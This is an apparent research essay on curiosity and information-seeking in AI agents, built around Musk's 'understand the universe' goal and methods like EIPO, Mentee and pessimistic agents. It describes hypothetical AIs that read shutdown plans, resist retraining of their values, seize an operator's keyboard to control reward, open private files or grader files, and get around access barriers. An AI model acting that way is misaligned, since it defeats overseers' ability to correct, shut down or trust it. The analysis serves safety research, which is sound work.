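The AI could do harm even if its concern for the man inside eventually outweighed its curiosity. Suppose it values each second of delay at −0.8 because it cares about him. It values watching him at 2 for the first second, 1 for the next and 0.5 for the third, because there is less left to learn each time. The AI watches for two seconds and then goes in.

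The reader objected that situations change. With its curiosity turned off, an AI might overlook a fire hose or fail to notice the floor getting hot. Byrnes pointed to the chess program, which learns to protect its queen without any special drive to do so. An AI that wants to get the man out has reason to look for a hose, and a sufficiently capable AI that kept failing to look would notice and correct this.

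Good's theorem supports Byrnes here, provided the AI can already judge what is worth knowing. The reader's worry is more convincing for an AI that is still learning to judge this, and Byrnes himself thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training. His main point still holds, because the rescuer's desire to save the man can lead it to find out what it needs to know, while the extra curiosity makes it stop to watch.

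### What a curious agent needs

A curious AI would also acquire convergent instrumental goals, including self-preservation, which Musk himself relies on. He told Patel that to understand the universe, "You have to be curious and you have to exist." He inferred that the AI would want intelligence to last longer and to grow in amount and variety. He meant this as a point in the plan's favour, but the intelligence need not be human. An AI that thought it understood the universe better than people do could pursue the same goal by spreading copies of itself or a variety of other machines.

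A curious agent, such as KL-KSA, has to survive to keep learning. It needs working sensors, a reliable memory, and materials and energy for experiments. In Alexander's scenario, the AI eventually takes the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. It also has reason to stay curious, because it would learn less about the universe if its developers retrained it to care more about office work.

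This gives the AI a second reason to want information about its overseers. Suppose it expects to learn 10 bits a day, or 3,650 bits over the next year, and a file describing how its operators would shut it down contains 1 bit. If reading the file raises the AI's chance of running all year by one percentage point, doing so adds about 36.5 bits to what it can expect to learn later. Built-in curiosity has then led to instrumental information-seeking, and the instrumental motive for reading the file is much stronger than curiosity about its contents.

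Most tasks limit how much an agent can gain in this way. For example, an agent that repairs a broken pump has little reason to keep itself running once the pump works. An agent trying to understand the universe would have no comparable point at which its work was done. A final goal of understanding is therefore open-ended, and the argument from convergence is most worrying for open-ended goals.

This applies only to an agent that plans for future discoveries. The game-playing agents with curiosity bonuses showed no such behavior beyond avoiding death in games. An agent that merely had a habit of opening doors would have no reason to guard its power supply, and one curious only about the result of a single short experiment would have little reason to. But Musk's AI would have to plan very far ahead, because he expects it to care about how humanity turns out.

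### Curiosity among other values

Alexander calls understanding the universe a very admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan. It has some advantages over other simple goals. An ideal knowledge-seeker can't satisfy itself with faked rewards, and it isn't attached to one fixed outcome. An AI built to maximize paperclips values the millionth as much as the first, and will turn everything else into more of them. A curious AI gains very little from a second copy of something it has already studied, so it has reason to preserve variety. If it doesn't yet know what it will want to ask about people, it also has reason to avoid doing anything irreversible to them.

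This is the strongest part of Musk's argument, and it may make a curious AI hesitate where a paperclip-maker wouldn't. But the hesitation would last only until the AI had asked its questions or made good enough records, because it has no attachment to any fixed outcome, including one in which people are alive.

Musk has been adding other values. In January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*, he gave Grok's goals as eternal curiosity about the deeper truth and "appreciation of beauty". In February he told Patel that he would urge Grok to expand human consciousness. In an interview that the magazine Tablet released on 1 December, he praised freedom of action and thought, self-expression and reward for merit, and said people should "try to imbue AI with those values", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction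 About The Future Of God* (2026). In Huxiu's edited translation of the same interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls an idea he liked from a safety conference in Puerto Rico years ago, which was to have AI maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, so long as nobody infringes on anyone else.

Musk also offered a different reason to keep people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that he thinks humans could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence turns out to be fragile, because they are resilient on Earth. That would make people useful to an AI only until it became robust enough to do without them.

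As a value for an AI, freedom protects people better than beauty does, because an AI might find an empty valley more beautiful than a town. But adding freedom gives up the main attraction of the 2023 plan, which was that nobody would have to decide whose morality to use. Musk himself says the values he listed in December "are not worldwide".

Respect for people's freedom would keep the AI from putting them in tanks or shutting them in a reserve, but the AI would need other values too. It would have to care about people's welfare as an end in itself, or it could still use some of them as a control group. It would have to value people themselves, and not just information about them, or it could replace them with simulations. It would have to be honest with them as well as right about the world. Because its developers might get some of this wrong, it would also have to let people correct it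 or switch it off, even if that ended its research.

These values would then provide most of the protection for people. Curiosity could still help, for example by making the AI keep asking people what they want instead of settling for a guess.

The AI's safety also depends on how it combines its values. The rescuer at the burning house cared about the man and still left him there for two seconds. As with the private files, a fixed weight on harm may not protect people when the AI could learn a great deal, as one that wants to understand the universe could. If one lethal experiment would settle a question about every galaxy, an AI that only weighed harm against knowledge might well run it. To be safe, it would have to rule out some experiments however much it could learn from them.

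## Removing or limiting each hazard

Built-in curiosity is easier to remove than goal-driven information seeking. A designer can remove a curiosity bonus by deleting a line of code, although the agent may keep much of what it learned from the bonus. Gathering information for a task comes from planning under uncertainty, so no single line of code produces it.

### Whether training can do without curiosity

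Steven Byrnes expects that an AI that learns from scratch will need a curiosity drive early in training, but that its developers can probably turn the drive off later. For example, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell will eventually know a lot about the world and itself. By then it will have learned from experience that following up surprises leads to better solar cells, so it will do so without the drive. Early in training, it needs the drive because it doesn't have that experience yet. Byrnes also doubts that curiosity is enough at that stage, since the AI might spend eternity finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He suspects that it would also need a built-in tendency to attend to things like people and language.

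In a comment on Soares's argument, Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, thinks that many AI systems may never need curiosity. He argues that training produces curiosity where it raises reward, and that animals need it because of limits that machines don't share. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit the brain of an adult cat, but a manufacturer can copy trained weights into every new robot cat. An animal also has to gain more from learning than it loses within its own lifetime, whereas a fleet of robots can pool its experience. Such a fleet might learn enough without curiosity from simulations, records of human behaviour, or simple random exploration. It could also do without curiosity by giving each robot one hypothesis about the world to act on until the robot succeeds or is destroyed, though most of these robots would look like fanatics.

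Giving each agent a hypothesis drawn according to its probability would remove the drive to seek information but not the danger, because this is Thompson sampling, to which the destruction theorem applies. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots assigns a 2% probability to the hypothesis that a solvent is harmless in rivers. About 20 of them will act as if it were true. If it is false, the fleet's owner can replace those robots, but people downstream may be left with a permanently damaged river.

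Language models may still need a drive to explore, even though they start with much of what people have written. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that training language-model agents only to complete tasks did not reliably teach them to explore. In an unfamiliar environment, these agents tended to stop early or keep returning to the same few places. The paper tested agents in text-based worlds that involved housework, science experiments and crafting with hidden recipes. For each world, it listed checkpoints that a competent explorer should discover, such as locations, important objects and what the objects can do. An agent's score is the fraction of these checkpoints it finds.

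Ye and colleagues then used this score as a reward, alternating rounds of training on exploration with rounds of training on tasks. The resulting agents explored more and did better on their tasks. They did better still when they could first explore without a task, summarize what they had learned, and consult the summary while working. The open models in the study had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the most capable models may need such a reward less.

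This reward is a form of built-in curiosity, but it is usefully limited because an agent can't earn more once it has found everything on the list. The reward includes no penalty for harm, so an agent could score well by switching on every appliance in a kitchen. An agent that explores before it knows its task also can't rule anything out as irrelevant, which is one of the restraints on an agent that seeks information only for a task. However, developers can run a separate exploration phase in a copy of the environment, where a broken appliance doesn't matter.

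### What a discontinued bonus leaves behind

Developers can remove the curiosity bonus at the end of training or partway through. Removing it at the end doesn't change the trained agent, because its weights stay the same. If developers remove it earlier, the remaining training on task reward may undo what the agent learned from the bonus, but only where curiosity reduces that reward.

Training can put only very weak pressure on an agent to stop reading irrelevant information. Suppose an agent will earn 1 point for a repair that is 50 steps away, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The repair is now worth 0.605 points. Reading an irrelevant memo on the way takes two steps and lowers this to 0.593. If the developers don't discount later rewards and the agent has plenty of time, reading the memo doesn't reduce its total reward, so training doesn't discourage the habit.

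*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested a curiosity bonus that faded during training on Atari games. The fading bonus generally led to better scores than a constant one, but some games seemed to need more exploration late in training. In *Carnival*, for example, scores jumped near the end when another method gave curiosity more weight again. A developer who turns the bonus off at a fixed point in training may therefore do so too early. These experiments measured scores, which can't show whether an agent still sought novelty when it had nothing to gain.

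OpenAI's models offer an analogy in their habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward signal connected with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March, after launching GPT-5.4, and the mentions fell. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI explained that once training has rewarded a verbal habit, "later training can spread or reinforce it elsewhere", especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data.

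This case shows that a rewarded habit can appear outside the setting in which the reward applied. It isn't a clean test of what happens when a reward stops, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal and also filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data, which suggests that developers who drop a curiosity bonus should check their data as well as their code. Curiosity would be harder to filter out, since a transcript of an agent opening an irrelevant file may look just like one of an agent being thorough.

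### Whether an AI would give up its own curiosity

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might well remove its own curiosity drive and calculate the value of information instead. But they also argue that an AI will refuse changes to what it values. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes and could redesign itself to pursue happiness instead. It correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but it declines because it also predicts that the change would lead to fewer cubes, just as a person would decline a pill that made them care only about cubes.

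The same reasoning applies to an AI that values discovery for its own sake. If it gave up that value, it would make fewer discoveries, so by its current standards the change would be a loss. The two claims are consistent only if the curiosity the AI replaces is only a means to another goal.

Suppose an AI's curiosity drive leads it to make 80 improvements to solar cells in a year and solve 20 useless puzzles. If it instead calculated what was worth investigating, it would make 95 improvements and solve no puzzles. It should switch if it values only the improvements, but if it values each puzzle as much as an improvement, it keeps the drive because 100 is more than 95. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect pressure towards efficiency only in AIs that don't prefer to investigate in an emotional way.

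An AI whose goal was to understand everything would also have good reason to replace an urge as inefficient as human curiosity with a calculation of how to learn the most. It would then feel no curiosity in the human sense, but it would pursue discovery more effectively and could be more dangerous.

Real systems may not separate means from final goals neatly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained AIs to be messy, and say that self-reflection would complicate things further. We can't tell in advance whether such an AI would treat an only partly useful urge to explore as a defect or as part of what it cares about.

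If the curiosity drive might become a final goal, developers would do better to remove it before the AI can understand and resist the change. That timing is difficult if Byrnes is right that an AI can do without the drive once it is knowledgeable about the world and itself, because by then it may also know enough to recognize that its developers plan to remove the drive.

### When useful inquiry hardens into an end

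An AI may also come to value information for its own sake without anyone designing it to. Yudkowsky and Soares say that language models may come to hold some instrumental strategies as final goals, as humans did. They imagine an AI that wants computer code to use memory elegantly because an instinct for this once served another goal and training made it permanent. Information seeking is a likely candidate to become a final goal in the same way, since it helps with so many tasks.

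Suppose that in every training task an error log contains a clue worth 0.4 points, and opening the log subtracts 0.1. An agent that always opens the log scores the same as one that first checks whether the log is relevant, so training doesn't favour either. After training, the agent that always opens the log will keep opening logs that have nothing to do with its work.

At that stage the agent has only a habit. The habit would become a final goal if the agent came to represent information as worth having and made plans to get it when its usual sources were unavailable. This might not happen, but because it can, an agent trained without a curiosity bonus could still be curious.

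Developers can make the first stage less likely by including tasks in which the information is useless. If the log is relevant in only half of the tasks, always opening it earns an average of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.10 points. Opening it only when it is relevant earns 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15. Training then rewards the agent for being selective, provided that it has some way to tell when the log is relevant and loses points for opening it.

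### What can change in an instrumental agent

With the perfect test, the agent repairing the pump succeeds every time, but if its designers somehow made it indifferent to what it could learn, its success rate would fall to 60%. The agents Ye and colleagues studied had a milder version of this problem, since they often acted on what they had learned in training without checking whether it applied. An agent that never looked for information would be safer in some ways, but it couldn't debug a program or diagnose a patient.

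Designers can instead change which information is worth taking. In the inequality V > c + w·h, they can raise w, the weight that the agent gives to harm. They can lower V by supplying the information from a harmless source, or by letting the agent abandon a task that it can't complete. They can also block access to the information, but this works only if the barrier holds. An agent for which the information is still valuable has an incentive to look for a way around the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

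Cohen and colleagues note that parents similarly try to make their children's surroundings safe to explore, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time children leave home, they should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

An agent can also ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues list several proposed rules for when it should. Under one, the agent asks when its estimates for the best and worst actions are close together. Under others, it asks when it is likely to receive a very low reward or when its situation doesn't resemble any it knows. These rules protect against mistakes in pursuing reward. None of them would make an agent ask before breaking into a server to get a useful password if it was in a familiar situation and confident of succeeding.

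### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores for the sake of learning. It hands control to a mentor instead, such as a human expert, and watches. It keeps two sets of hypotheses, one about how the world works and one about how the mentor behaves, and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more about either. Its probability of handing over control at a given step is

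β = Σₘ 1/(m(m + 1)) × averageₖ min{1, (η/m) Vₘ,ₖ}

Here m is the length of a possible stretch of mentoring, and Vₘ,ₖ is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. Averaging over the last m steps gives Mentee a chance of completing a long lesson once it has begun. The designers choose η to set how readily Mentee asks for mentoring. If η is 0.1 and one step of watching would provide 2 bits, the term for m = 1 contributes ½ × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. When only 0.2 bits remain to be learned, that term contributes 1 point.

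Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero, as Inq's probability of exploring does. In their grid of traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, because it could return to a reward dispenser that the mentor had only passed at random.

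A mentor who acts has an advantage over a supervisor who only vetoes dangerous actions. In a complicated environment, a supervisor might not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, but the sequence may be so unusual that a mentor would never take it.

Mentee limits only exploration for its own sake. When it isn't asking for help, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward, which can include dangerous experiments that it expects to increase its reward. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's example that considers taking over the operator's keyboard reasons this way. Cohen and colleagues say they can't guarantee Mentee's safety overall, because it might generalise badly from what it has learned and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The method also takes up the mentor's time and requires a trustworthy mentor. Mentee may never discover a good option that its mentor doesn't try.

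### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent to avoid such experiments. It selects its models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then scores each plan by how well the plan does under the least favorable of these models, and picks the plan with the highest score.

In the keyboard example, the agent had 1,000 steps left and earned 0.6 points per step by working. Suppose it is now 99% sure that its reward is whatever number someone types, and 1% sure that its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. An agent that maximises expected reward would seize the keyboard. Working throughout earns 600 points under either model. If the second model is true, an agent that seizes the keyboard earns nothing for one step, then can return to work and finish with 599.4. A pessimistic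 agent that considers both models therefore keeps working, although it gives up an almost certain gain of 400 points. With β at 0.95, however, it would consider only the first model and seize the keyboard, so β must be at least 0.99 to prevent this.

Cohen and Hutter prove a more general result about events that have never happened before. For any such event E that a program could recognise within certain limits of time and memory, the agent can imagine a twin of the real world in which reward stops forever once E happens. Until E happens, the twin makes exactly the same predictions as the real world, so experience can't count against it. As long as the twin is in the group of models that the agent considers, any plan that leads to E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or asks its mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero. The chance that it ever causes E before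 the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / w(twin)

where w(twin) is the probability that the agent gave to the twin world at the start. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, and E can be harm to other people as well as to the agent. This is close to the reverse of the destruction theorem.

The bound implies that the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the agent starts by giving the twin a probability of one in a million, keeping the chance of E below 1% requires β to be above 99.999999%. The agent would then have to consider a vast number of models, and Cohen and Hutter say the calculation is intractable unless the class of models is very simple. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The protection also applies to beneficial new events, so a pessimistic agent might refuse to try a new cure. It does not cover anything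 that has already happened, so it would not stop the agent from opening private files if the mentor has ever opened a colleague's.

Pessimism restrains instrumental information-seeking only when the agent thinks looking might be dangerous. When the agent is sure that looking is safe, pessimism can make information more attractive. In the broken pump example, either repair has a worst-case reward of 0, because the other part may be the faulty one. The perfect test raises the worst case to 1, so a pessimistic agent would give up a reward of up to 1 to run it, whereas an agent that maximises expected reward would give up only 0.4.

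The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, although one action always gives twice the reward of the other. The pessimistic agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that pessimism prevents tampering with rewards, and they think people should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments like this one than from worrying ones.

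### Curiosity under a constraint

Chen and colleagues address a different problem, that an agent rewarded for both curiosity and its task may neglect the task. In one of their test environments, a goal at the top of a map gives a task reward, while dots in a corridor at the bottom change places every round and so keep producing a curiosity bonus. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards may stay in the corridor and never find the goal.

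Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), lets an agent be curious only if this doesn't reduce its task reward. The agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, subject to the condition that it earns as much task reward as the best policy trained for that alone. Nobody knows in advance how much that is, so the program trains a second policy on task reward and compares the two. In effect, it gives the curious policy the reward

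(1 + α)eₜ + iₜ

where eₜ is the task reward and iₜ is the curiosity bonus. When the curious policy falls behind the other one, the program raises α, which makes the task count for more. When the curious policy is ahead, α falls. In the corridor environment, α fell until the agent found the goal, and later rose.

Across 61 Atari games, an agent trained with EIPO had about a 65% chance of beating one trained only on the score, compared with 49% for an agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus. EIPO also beat the fading bonus 59% of the time, and it did about as well as an ordinary bonus in the games where curiosity helps most. Its results were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus. EIPO takes more computation than adding the bonus to the score because it trains two policies.

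The constraint limits built-in curiosity but not the instrumental motive. In the example with the private files, suppose the designers count the penalty of 0.2 for opening a file as part of the task reward. The constraint then rules out opening the promotion memo, because that lowers the task reward, even though the curiosity bonus is 0.25. It also rules out the fourth file, which the agent opened only because the two motives added up to more than the penalty. But the agent still opens the error log and the file about the grader, because each of them raises its task reward. If the designers leave privacy out of the task reward, and reading the memo takes no time from the task, the constraint doesn't stop the agent from reading the memo either.

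### Learning to touch gently

A penalty for harm can limit both motives, since it applies whatever the agent's reason for acting. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a robot hand that had touch sensors in its fingertips. They defined an impact m as the increase in force from one moment to the next, and set the penalty for each sensor at

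−m × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2)))]

An impact of 1 newton costs about 0.12 and an impact of 5 newtons costs nearly 5, so a light touch is almost free.

In simulation, the hand had to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. Without a penalty, it quickly learned to hit the block hard. When the penalty was added, it learned to avoid touching anything, because it encountered the penalty before the reward. An ordinary bonus for surprise didn't solve the problem, because the hand explored interesting positions in the air but made little contact with the block.

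The researchers then made the hand curious about the penalty. A model predicted the size of each penalty, and the hand earned a bonus when the prediction was wrong. The bonus shrank for severe impacts, because the hand only had to learn that these were bad, not exactly how bad. With this bonus, the hand learned to increase its force gradually, and it learned as fast as the hand that had no penalty. It also learned to press a fragile block that broke if an impact exceeded 3 newtons, which the hand trained only on task reward never learned to do. On a real robot, this bonus again worked better than one for general surprise, though each version had only three runs.

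Curiosity made the robot safer here because the designers made it curious about the harm they wanted to avoid. An agent that handles private files might likewise benefit from learning which files are sensitive by checking their permissions or asking their owners. But the robot could learn from light taps and had a sensor that measured each one. No such sensor exists for many of the harms an agent can do with information, and some have no mild version it could learn from. Even the robot's penalty covered only contact that its fingertips sensed, so it would have received no penalty for knocking over a glass with its wrist.
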